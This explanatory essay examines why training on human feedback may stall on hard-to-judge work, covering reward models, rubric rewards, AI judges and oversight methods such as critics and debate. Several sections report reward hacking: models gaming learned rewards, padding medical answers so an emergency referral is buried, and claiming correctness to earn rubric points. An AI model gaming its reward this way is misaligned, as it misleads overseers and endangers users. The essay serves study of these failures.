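# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback may stall where human judgement is slow, scarce or unreliable

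## How training on human feedback works, and when its signal fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to define with rules, such as the helpfulness of an answer or the clarity of a summary. It became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the method with much of ChatGPT's success.

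RLHF relies on the assumption that people can recognise good work even when they could not easily produce it. This is safe enough for a two-sentence summary of a forum post, but much less safe for a research proposal or policy advice, where results may take years to appear and experienced reviewers often misjudge quality. If people cannot tell which of two such outputs is better, collecting more of their ratings may not make a model better at these tasks.

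### From one comparison to a trained model

The procedure starts with comparisons. In an early demonstration, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), researchers at OpenAI generated several summaries of each Reddit post, showed them in pairs to hired raters and asked which was better. They gathered 64,832 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses at a time. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of responses, so ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons.

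Next, the developers fit a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it outputs a single number instead of text. The number stands for how much people would like the output. To connect numbers with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B when their scores are $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

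Suppose a research funder wants a model that writes proposals. Proposal A extends an established line of work, and proposal B tests an unusual idea. The half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, and this gap of 0.8 gives a predicted chance of 0.69 that a rater picks A. After the rater chooses, the fitting procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to that choice. The loss is 0.37 if the rater picks A and 1.17 if the rater picks B. The procedure then moves the two scores in proportion to the probability the model had given to the rejected proposal, so a vote for B shifts them more than twice as far as a vote for A. Over many votes, the gap settles where the predicted chance matches the observed share of votes. If 70 raters in 100 prefer A, it settles at ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The scores therefore record how often people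 choose one output over another, but not why.

In the last step the language model writes outputs to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. No person looks at these outputs. InstructGPT's final stage used 31,000 prompts without a single human label. Stiennon and colleagues gave the reward for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

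$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of the output under the model in training, $\pi_0$ its probability under the model as it stood at the start, and $\beta$ the price of drifting away from that start. Stiennon and colleagues had two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto one style of output, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind that the reward model saw when they fitted it.

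The size of $\beta$ strongly affects how far training shifts the model. Suppose A and B are the only two proposals the model can write, and it starts out equally likely to write either. With $\beta$ at 0.4, training settles with A at 88%. Both proposals then have the same reward after the penalty, about 0.97, so no further shift can raise the average. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds in favour of A rise to roughly 3,000 to one, so the model practically always writes A, even though only 69 raters in 100 prefer it.

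The method worked well for summaries. Raters preferred the output of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to human-written summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He argued that it measures "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans" and not whether the language model has solved the problem, and that developers cannot run RLHF for long before the language model learns to game the score. He added that nobody had yet convincingly shown reinforcement learning with real rewards, the equivalent of winning a game, on a language model in an open domain at scale. This was fair at the time, but it began to change the next month when OpenAI released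 o1, though mainly for tasks with answers that a program can check.

### Rewards that a program can check

Replace one term in the reward formula and RLHF becomes a different method. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards drops the reward model's score and puts the result of an automatic check in its place. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the simplest form, in which $y^*$ is a known correct answer:

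$$R(y,y^*) = \mathbf{1}[\,y \equiv y^*\,]$$

The reward is one if the output matches the answer and zero otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where such checks exist. Mathematics has proof checkers such as Lean, code has unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones), and games have wins and losses. The penalty for drifting from the starting model can stay the same.

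*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives one of the clearest accounts of the method. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format so that a simple rule could mark it. The team did not use learned reward models at this stage because it had observed that models in large-scale training find ways to score well on them without doing the task.

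The use of automatic checks explains much of the progress in mathematics and code. A check costs almost nothing and takes seconds, so developers can run it on as many attempts as their computers can generate. A proof checker also applies the same standard to every proof, however much training has changed the model. Only the result counts, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes, so nobody has to demonstrate a method. The model tries its own methods, and training reinforces those that succeed.

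By December 2025, Karpathy (2025) was describing training on verifiable rewards as a new major stage, alongside RLHF, in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. He argued that objective rewards allow much longer training runs, and he attributed most of that year's progress in capability to those runs, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *2025: The year in LLMs*. This is an insider's interpretation, not a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with the results. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems new to the competition.

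Checks also have flaws. Code can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong. On very hard problems, correct attempts may be so rare that the model has almost nothing to learn from. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), compares this difficulty to estimating the probability of rare events.

More importantly, a verifier rewards only what it checks. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) trained models with either a verifier or a reward model, then tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. Training on questions from the web gave a score of 35.1 with a verifier and 47.8 with a reward model. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model gave 61.2. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3. Because the judge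 was a language model, these scores measure appeal to a judge more directly than quality. They do show that training with a verifier does little to increase this appeal, and they help explain why developers still use both verifiers and reward models.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Leike (2024), in the July talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offered a way to distinguish tasks that suit a verifier from those that don't. Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, works on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He asked his audience to picture a yes-or-no question that has a true answer nobody can look up, such as whether an AI agent harmed someone somewhere in a long series of actions, or whether a piece of alignment research is good. He said developers could still pay people to answer most such questions,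 but he did not expect that to last. Later that year, he named the two kinds of task "crisp" and "fuzzy" in "Crisp and fuzzy tasks", a post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, have since distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones more precisely. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) define a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, as one with clear criteria for success and an answer that experts reliably agree on. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. The paper's mildest example of a fuzzy task is deciding whether an image contains a bus. This fits the definition a little awkwardly, since people seldom disagree about buses, but it counts as fuzzy because nobody can spell out the rule they use. People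 still judge it easily, and RLHF can work on such tasks.

A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is wrong in systematic ways. Bowkis and colleagues' main example is judging research. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They abandoned the idea because of an experiment in 1887 and a new theory in 1905, not because of better reviewing.

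Bowkis and colleagues conclude from this that human approval on such tasks does not show that an output is correct, and that training on approval is not enough. The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, so the dispute is about how many important tasks meet the definition and how badly people do on them. Whether a task meets it also depends on who is judging. Some tasks are hard for a layperson to supervise but easy for a specialist, and Bowkis and colleagues propose using these for experiments because the specialist can supply the right answer.

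### Four ways the ratings fail

People who say that RLHF does not work on hard tasks may be referring to quite different problems. The funder with its two proposals could face all of them.

There may be too few ratings. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of rater hours on summaries of under 48 tokens, or about 35 words. If a specialist needs two hours to compare two research proposals, collecting as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues did would take about 130,000 hours, or nearly seventy years of full-time work for one person. In their experiments, each doubling of the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%. Judges are also scarce for testing. *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmarks contain too few fuzzy tasks because there is not enough capacity to grade them. Money, written scoring criteria and language models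 that grade in people's place all ease the shortage. But Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regard the trade-off between cost and quality as built into the method, because budgets are limited.

Ratings may also arrive too late. Preference data works best when raters judge the outputs of the model in training or a closely related one, because different models write in different ways. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a vendor delivers ratings in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. A research project that takes three years is too slow for that schedule. By the time the funder knows whether proposal A led anywhere, the model that wrote it is long out of use. If the funder chose only A, it will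 never learn how B would have done. The raters therefore have to guess at the outcome, and the reward model is trained on their guesses. This wait for results, the feedback delay, would cause the same problem even if the funder could hire every good reviewer in the field.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Some are random, as when one reviewer is tired or another skips the appendix, and these tend to cancel out across many reviewers. Others are systematic, meaning that reviewers share them. If nearly all reviewers overrate confident prose and a familiar method, a hundred of them will favour A for the same bad reason as one. More time does not always help. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and others in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors, despite having unlimited time. Summaries are easier to check than proposals because the reader has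 the original text, while a proposal has nothing comparable to check against until somebody does the research.

Finally, raters may disagree about what makes a proposal good. One reviewer wants projects that will surely produce something, another wants a small chance of a breakthrough, and neither is mistaken. The reward model cannot distinguish this kind of disagreement from error. If 70 raters prefer A and 30 prefer B, it fits a reward gap of 0.85 whether the 30 misread the proposals or value different things. Training on that reward then pushes the model towards what the 70 prefer.

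Agreement rates also can't show whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they hold different standards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the raters who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Raters would agree about that often if they all held one standard and each independently misapplied it in 16% of cases. They would also agree about that often if they never made mistakes but 16% of them held the opposite standard. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help distinguish the two situations, because mistakes vary from one occasion to the next and standards mostly stay the same. More raters will average out mistakes, but if standards differ, somebody has to decide which one to use.

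### What a stall is

A stall is the point at which more training on human ratings no longer improves the work itself, even if its score from the reward model keeps rising. When Stiennon and colleagues trained increasingly hard against one fixed reward model, raters judged that the summaries first got better and then got worse, an effect known as over-optimisation. That alone is not yet a stall, because the developers could collect fresh ratings on the new summaries, refit the reward model and continue training. Training has stalled when fresh ratings, from the same kind of raters working in the same way, do not help either.

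A developer would notice a stall in summarisation, but a stall in writing research proposals could go unseen for years, with scores rising and reviewers saying they were pleased, until the funded projects proved no better than before. "Stall" here refers only to improvement from RLHF. A model whose RLHF has stalled on proposals might still get better at them through a larger base model or skills learned from mathematics and code.

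Whether RLHF is bound to stall on such work depends on how well a reviewer's opinion today predicts the result, because the funder cannot wait three years for each training signal. Even a weak prediction may be useful if training cannot exploit its errors.

Bad judging may be a problem of scale, or there may be no general method for getting good judgements. If the problem is scale, more reviewers, better pay and longer reading times will produce good ratings for proposals, and later for other kinds of work. If there is no general method, people must find out separately for each kind of work who judges it well and how to ask them, and for some kinds nobody may have found out yet. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction. They class mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable within RLHF, but people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks as fundamental, meaning that overcoming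 it would take a method other than RLHF.

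## The view that more and better raters will be enough

People who hold this view can point to the limited expertise of past raters. The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT covered whatever subjects users asked about, and few can have been experts in more than one or two of these. A reward model trained on their choices would probably be no better than they were at recognising a good research proposal. Specialists cost more, but developers could afford them. At $200 an hour, the proposal comparisons that would take one specialist nearly seventy years would cost about $26 million. Developers may not need that many comparisons. If a model can learn to grade as a specialist would, a few thousand expert judgements could be enough for it to score millions of outputs.

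Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) take this view of writing in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta's research group FAIR. They claim that standard reinforcement learning could already produce superhuman writers, and that the obstacle is a reward model that fails to recognise expert prose. If they are right, the remaining task is to get expert judgement into the reward. Developers can hire specialists to make the comparisons, ask them to write down their criteria, train an AI judge on their labels, or collect their reasons along with their verdicts. Having specialists compare outputs is the simplest option, but it is slow and gives a clear signal only where they agree. Specialists in psychiatry, for example, often disagree.

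### How a checklist becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an output. An expert can write one for a task in advance, and an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs) can apply it to every attempt during training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presented this method as a middle ground between automatic checks, which are simple but narrow, and preference rankings, which can cover anything but are costly and reflect raters' quirks.

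The judge decides whether the output meets each criterion. The usual reward, in the form that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives, is the share of the available points that the output earns:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that output $y$ meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose the research funder asks an experienced reviewer for a rubric, and an AI judge applies it to the conventional proposal A and the unusual proposal B.

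| Criterion | Weight | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment could prove the main hypothesis wrong | 8 | no | yes |
| The proposal explains what earlier work left open | 3 | yes | yes |
| It has a timeline with milestones | 3 | yes | no |
| It justifies the budget | 3 | yes | no |
| It lists risks and fallback plans | 3 | yes | no |
| **Reward** | | **12/20 = 0.60** | **11/20 = 0.55** |

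Proposal A wins, although its experiment could not show that its hypothesis is wrong. The reviewer gave by far the largest weight to whether the experiment could do this, but three criteria for routine paperwork together outweigh it.

In training, the model typically writes several outputs for the same prompt, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average, so only the relative rewards matter. A model that wrote both proposals would learn to write more like A.

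Rubrics do improve on asking a judge for a single overall mark. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, compared a model trained on a judge's single mark with others trained on rubrics. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI, the single-mark model scored 0.2489 and the best rubric model 0.3194, a relative gain of 28%. But HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, so it favours models that have learned to satisfy them.

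The quality of the criteria matters too. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), written for Surge AI, a company that sells expert data, recommends splitting criteria as finely as is practical, writing them around what the user intended, and calibrating the AI judge. In Scale AI's very specific rubric for a West Virginia tax case, one criterion was whether the answer explained that the "true object" of a service was counting inventory and not processing data. A lawyer can write that criterion because the court has already ruled. Someone reviewing research proposals doesn't yet know which hypotheses will turn out to be true, so their criteria have to rely on signs of good work that are visible now.

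### What AI judges get wrong

Even a good rubric needs a judge that applies it correctly. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists several known biases. An AI judge may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, because it is longer, or because the judge wrote it. It also grades answers badly when it could not solve the problem itself, which seriously limits the use of AI judges for hard work.

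These biases can reverse a ranking. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared literature reviews written by people with reviews written by AI models. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but the AI judge gave them an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2 a score of 2,490. On the standard Elo scale, this gap means that a human draft would win about one in 280,000 comparisons with GPT-5.2. The same judge agreed moderately well with experts on whether a review covered the expected papers, with a correlation of 0.55. It did worse at judging whether the claims had support and whether the suggestions for research were good.

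Judges' verdicts may also depend less on the answer than users assume. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained simple classifiers on the text of rubrics alone, and the classifiers could partly predict the judges' verdicts. When the researchers reversed an answer or a criterion, the verdict should have changed but often stayed the same.

Stronger judges make fewer of these mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another study from Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong AI judge. At regular intervals, they had three leading models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. During medical training, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with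 the strong one. The weak judge's most common error was to pass an answer that met only part of a criterion.

This is good evidence for the optimistic view, because a better grader removed most of the false credit. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether the answers themselves were better.

### When the rubric score rises and the answers get worse

AI judges compared the answers of the model trained with the strong judge with those of the same model before training. Judges given the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most rubric items checked whether an answer mentioned certain things, and few took points off for padding or errors, so even a judge that applied the rubrics perfectly would have rewarded the wrong change.

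*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to testing expert opinion. The study trained a small model on medical rubrics, then scored it on two sets of criteria from HealthBench. The first set consisted of checklists for individual cases, similar to those used in training, and the model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The second consisted of criteria that practising physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, and the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI judge applied both sets, so no physician read the answers.

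The trained model's answers were about four times as long. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Editing and rescoring the untrained model's answers had revealed the cause before any training. Naming one more concrete item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore increase its reward by replacing that advice with a medical term.

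The same fault let proposal A win. When the authors grouped the criteria so that an answer had to meet every criterion in a group to earn any of its points, they recovered a third of the loss without rewording the criteria. In the funder's case, the first two criteria could form one group and the three about planning another. Proposal A would then score 9/20, or 0.45, and B would win with 0.55. The full method, which also gives each group a condition that cancels its points, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, well above 26.0 but still below the untrained model's 54.1.

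Other researchers have changed the weight given to each criterion during training. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed in *Focal Reward* that models satisfy easy criteria such as fluency early on, but a sum with fixed weights keeps rewarding those criteria. Their method shifts weight towards criteria that the model still fails. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it raised the average over six benchmarks to 60.0, from 58.6 with the best fixed weights. Scoring each answer by its weakest criterion gave only 54.0. Such strict scoring therefore does not help everywhere, and nobody has yet found a rule for combining criteria that suits every task.

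A rubric can also stop providing a training signal. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that after 600 training steps, in 41.2% of groups, all eight answers earned full marks. The algorithm learns from differences in score within a group, so it could learn nothing from the rubric in those groups. The paper also reports that some answers gained points merely by claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric.

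These failures do not occur in every kind of task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, AI judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's creative and practical writing to the original model's. The damage was clearest in medicine, where one decision can matter more than everything else in the answer.

People can often repair the reward when they can test the product. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a model that makes interactive web pages for lessons. Its developers found that training had produced games that looked convincing but couldn't be played. They added a program that opens each page and tries the controls, and the share of pages that human testers found unusable fell from 25% to 10%. The developers could correct the mistake because a tester discovers a dead button in seconds. A physician can notice a buried referral in a minute or two. But a reviewer who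 has written a bad rubric for research proposals may not find out until the projects have failed, and hiring more reviewers will not reveal the mistake any sooner.

### Learning judgement that experts cannot write down

Some expert judgement never reaches a rubric because experts cannot put it into words. A model might still learn it from examples of their decisions. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, tested this at the investment firm Bridgewater, in collaboration with the AI company Thinking Machines. They chose six routine tasks:

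- deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional
- deciding whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading
- deciding whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question
- separating recurring research documents from those that also contain new analysis, and finding where the new analysis ends
- finding where the standard text begins in a document
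- finding where the standard text begins in an email

Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they do them. For example, they considered an article about US stocks falling after Donald Trump threatened new tariffs on China relevant, but not one about him insisting that Greenland is his. With a simple prompt, leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed with the investors about half the time. Prompts written with the experts' help raised this to between 74.3% and 78.2%. Part of the gain came from replacing "relevant or not" with three labels, one of them for articles that were relevant to finance but of little interest to Bridgewater, such as news of a small company's stock market listing. Automatic prompt improvement added nothing more, and every model stayed below the 80% that investors said they would need to trust such a system.

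The team then trained an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on the investors' labels. They mixed the tasks during training and used reinforcement learning with a limit on how much any one example could change the model. They also used distillation, in which stronger models guide the model on answers it has written itself. The trained model had higher accuracy and recall than every leading model the team tested, at a fraction of the cost.

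This is probably the best evidence that some poor AI judgement is due to a shortage of expert attention. The investors' written instructions accounted for most of the models' improvement, and their labels supplied something the instructions had left out. But judging relevance to an investor is a fuzzy task, not a hard-to-supervise one. Su and colleagues defined accuracy as agreement with the investors, which is reasonable when the question is what those investors want to read. Training a model the same way on investors' forecasts would also teach it their forecasting errors.

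### Graders that favour expert writing

Some work already has labels of this kind, because editors, prize juries and readers have picked out good examples. Li and colleagues used such examples to correct AI judges of writing. Meta described the study on a research blog in September 2026 and published the full report in October.

The researchers removed one section, such as the abstract or the introduction, from well-written computer science papers and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. They then asked AI judges to choose between the replacement and the original, showing each pair in both orders. The judges preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judges used standard AI-written rubrics, the AI version won every time. The rubrics listed each paper's claims, methods and results, so a section that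 included a summary of the whole paper scored well, and the original lost points for details that its authors had sensibly left out.

The remedy was to learn the rubrics from the expert texts. An AI optimiser repeatedly rewrote the instructions for generating rubrics so that the human sections would score higher than the model's. It was told to base the difference on quality, not on superficial signs of authorship. On papers held back from this process, the AI sections had scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the human ones before the optimisation, and the human sections scored an average of 2.8 points higher after it. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, against the new rubrics, learned further rubrics from its remaining faults, and trained it again.

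An AI judge scored the model's writing on a scale where the human originals score 10. Training raised the model's score from 8.1 to 9.6 for paper sections and from 2.8 to 8.2 for stories, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 for Wikipedia articles. GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 on Wikipedia articles without this training. Li and colleagues suggest that the judge they used in training was too weak for that task.

Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work with the words "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report, noted that the human evidence for this claim consisted of 38 judgements. In 18 of them, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model 16 times. In the other 20, which compared stories, the trained model won 19 times. Results this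 lopsided are unlikely to be due to chance. But the judges were again members of the team, and every comparison was against the same Qwen model before training. The test shows that the method improved a mid-sized model, but it doesn't show whether the model now writes as well as the experts it learned from.

Two results in the report show why the repeated rounds were necessary. After the first round of training, the model's score on the first set of rubrics rose from 8.1 to 11.0, higher than the human originals, while its score on a second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. In the story task, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human texts. Adding a reward from a small program that measured features such as sentence length brought the average down to 20. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without the program, so the longer sentences had not lowered the AI judge's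 score.

The method needs examples of work already known to be good. Li and colleagues found that their rubrics separated human from AI writing much more clearly when the human papers were well written. There are plenty of published papers and prize-winning novels to use. A research funder could use old proposals that led to successful projects or highly cited papers, but there would be fewer of these. They would also show what worked years ago, among ideas that earlier reviewers had been willing to fund.

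### Reasons instead of scores

A specialist who spends two hours comparing two proposals and then picks one gives the developer one bit of information. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* compares this to a judge who thinks a cake needs more cherries but writes down only "4/5". The baker may have to bake many more cakes to find out what was missing. Since the judge has already done the thinking, writing down the reason takes little extra effort.

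In the Stanford team's method, an evaluator describes what worked and what did not, and a language model uses the accumulated comments to revise the best attempts so far. When the team tested it on designing molecules that bind to a chosen protein, it needed on average 3.8 times fewer runs of the binding simulator than a specialised reinforcement learning method. The same saving would be valuable where each evaluation takes a specialist an afternoon.

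However, the comments on molecules came from software that calculates their properties, so the experiment did not depend on anyone's opinion. The method also improves a particular molecule or text without changing the model's parameters. Written reasons make better use of a specialist's time, but they help only as far as they are sound. If a reviewer of B wrongly recommends a more familiar method, a clear explanation will lead to the wrong revision sooner.

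### Does bought expert data drive progress?

If skilled attention is the main shortage, AI companies' spending on experts should have a visible effect. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued that it does. He attributed much of the progress since GPT-3 to an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that records expert judgement as worked examples and training environments (tasks with a way to score the result). He said it would have been very difficult to make GPT-3.5 good at coding without human experts. He also cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, which builds such environments.

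Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought expert data mattered much less. He thought training environments had improved mainly because developers had learned which ones to build and now use AI to build them. He guessed that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data, and said losing the last two doublings of expert data would not make a huge difference. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it.

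Patel and Greenblatt could both be right, because Patel was asking what would happen with no expert data and Greenblatt what would happen with a quarter of it. If the first experts a company hires teach a model a great deal and later ones add little, expert data can be essential even though adding more helps only slightly. Stiennon and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since each doubling of their comparisons made the reward model only slightly more accurate. But that experiment added more ratings of the same kind, while Bridgewater gained by collecting labels that nobody had collected before. Where no developer has yet asked the right experts, the first data from them may still help a lot.

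Most of their evidence also comes from coding, where an expert can build a task and let a program check the answers. A company that buys those environments is buying verifiable rewards, so the purchase is weak evidence of what it would get from experts' opinions on work that no program can check.

Patel said he was running an experiment with a student, Jerry Han, to separate the effects of data and algorithms. They are training models on the best data of 2026 using methods from each year since 2019, and on each year's data using the best current methods. Greenblatt objected that the general training text of 2026 is better mostly because researchers have learned to filter it, not because experts wrote more of it. He suggested comparing current training methods using very little expert data against 2024 methods using a great deal of it. On coding tasks, automatic tests could show which approach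 did better. On research proposals, Patel and Greenblatt would need either judges they both trusted or several years to see which projects succeeded.

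## The view that people can judge hard work if they are given help

Hiring better raters does not help when even the best available reviewer misjudges the work. Researchers in scalable oversight, who study how to help people supervise work they could not judge unaided, would give that reviewer a smaller question. A funder who cannot tell whether a 40-page proposal is sound may still be able to judge whether one criticism of it is correct, whether one step in its reasoning holds, or which of two debaters is right about a disputed fact. An AI model finds the criticism, the step or the fact for the funder to judge.

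In his 2024 talk, Leike reasoned that evaluating something should be easier than producing it, and that a model's help should make evaluating easier still. The person then has to evaluate the help, but that should be an even easier task. Experiments can test whether people really do judge the help better than they judge the work itself.

### Critiques written by a model

The simplest kind of help is a list of faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write such lists for computer code. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and recorded each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. Knowing about at least one real bug made the critiques easier to compare, and raters agreed with one another more often. OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

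On code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the critic model's critiques to human contractors' 63% of the time. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques lowered the ratings of answers marked flawless by this much only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

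The critic also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Longer critiques listed more real bugs and more invented ones. When contractors edited the critic's list, it stayed about as complete and had fewer invented bugs, though still more than contractors produced alone.

People who find more bugs do not necessarily judge code better. Leike described a separate test where people judged whether a program was correct without running it. Those who had the critic's help did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be noise, and he called the result a resounding "maybe". McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted ratings to see whether it wrote better code, because this would have cost too much. They warned that a critic could remove some human biases and add new ones. If every rater uses the same critic, its mistakes become systematic errors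 in the ratings.

### Help with judging the help

Recursive reward modelling repeats the process on harder and harder tasks. Suppose the research funder starts with a model that checks the statistics in a proposal. People can rate its reports because they can redo the sums. Reviewers then use this checker to help them compare write-ups of pilot studies, and their comparisons train a second model to assess pilot studies. They use its assessments to help them compare whole proposals. People supply the ratings at every level, but they rely on models trained on their earlier ratings, so a mistake they miss at a low level can affect every level above it. McAleese and colleagues regarded critiques as only the first step of this method, and did not know when a second step would be appropriate or whether it would work.

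Another possibility is to train the main model to write work that people can check. Leike described an experiment with three models and grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers rewarded one model for correct solutions that convinced a small checking model, and a second for wrong solutions that convinced it. They rewarded the checker for telling the two apart. They also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. As this training went on, people judged more accurately and took less time, whereas ordinary training for correct answers made them less accurate. But the model solved far fewer problems than it could have, and the method needed problems with known answers.

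### A flawed claim in a debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI models through debate, in which two models argue about an answer and a judge decides who is right. The debate is zero-sum, so each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In the full version, every turn narrows the dispute until the judge can settle what remains.

Suppose proposal A relies on a pilot study in which a new coating doubled the life of a battery. The result is worthless because the laboratory kept the coated batteries cooler than the others, but the funder knows nothing about batteries. The first debater defends the study by saying that it tested 40 batteries of each kind. The second objects that heat shortens battery life and that the coated batteries were kept in a cooler room. The first replies that both groups were kept at 25°C. The second then narrows the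 dispute to the temperature log, which shows 25°C for the coated batteries and 45°C for the rest. The funder reads two lines of the log and decides for the second debater. After many debates like this, a model should learn that defending a flawed study lowers its reward.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from software. A dispute about a large change to a program narrows to one function, then to a library the function uses, and finally to which version of the library the company has installed. The judge can look that up without reading the program.

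Debate can save the judge a lot of work. An argument that divides in two at each of ten levels has 1,024 smallest steps, but the judge has to check only one of them if the debate follows a single branch to the end. This works only if the opposing debater knows which branch contains the flaw and the branch ends in evidence the judge can check, such as a temperature log. If the debaters disagree about whether anyone will want a new battery in ten years, the funder judging them has no such record to check.

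### Debates in front of human judges

The best-known evidence for debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). People chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. When two models that had the text argued for opposite answers, the judges were right 88% of the time. They were right 60% of the time with no help, and 78% of the time when a single model argued for an answer it had been assigned. This last arrangement, called consultancy, is closer to ordinary RLHF, in which the rater sees only the output of the model in training. Making the models more persuasive raised the accuracy of AI judges in debates and lowered it in consultancy.

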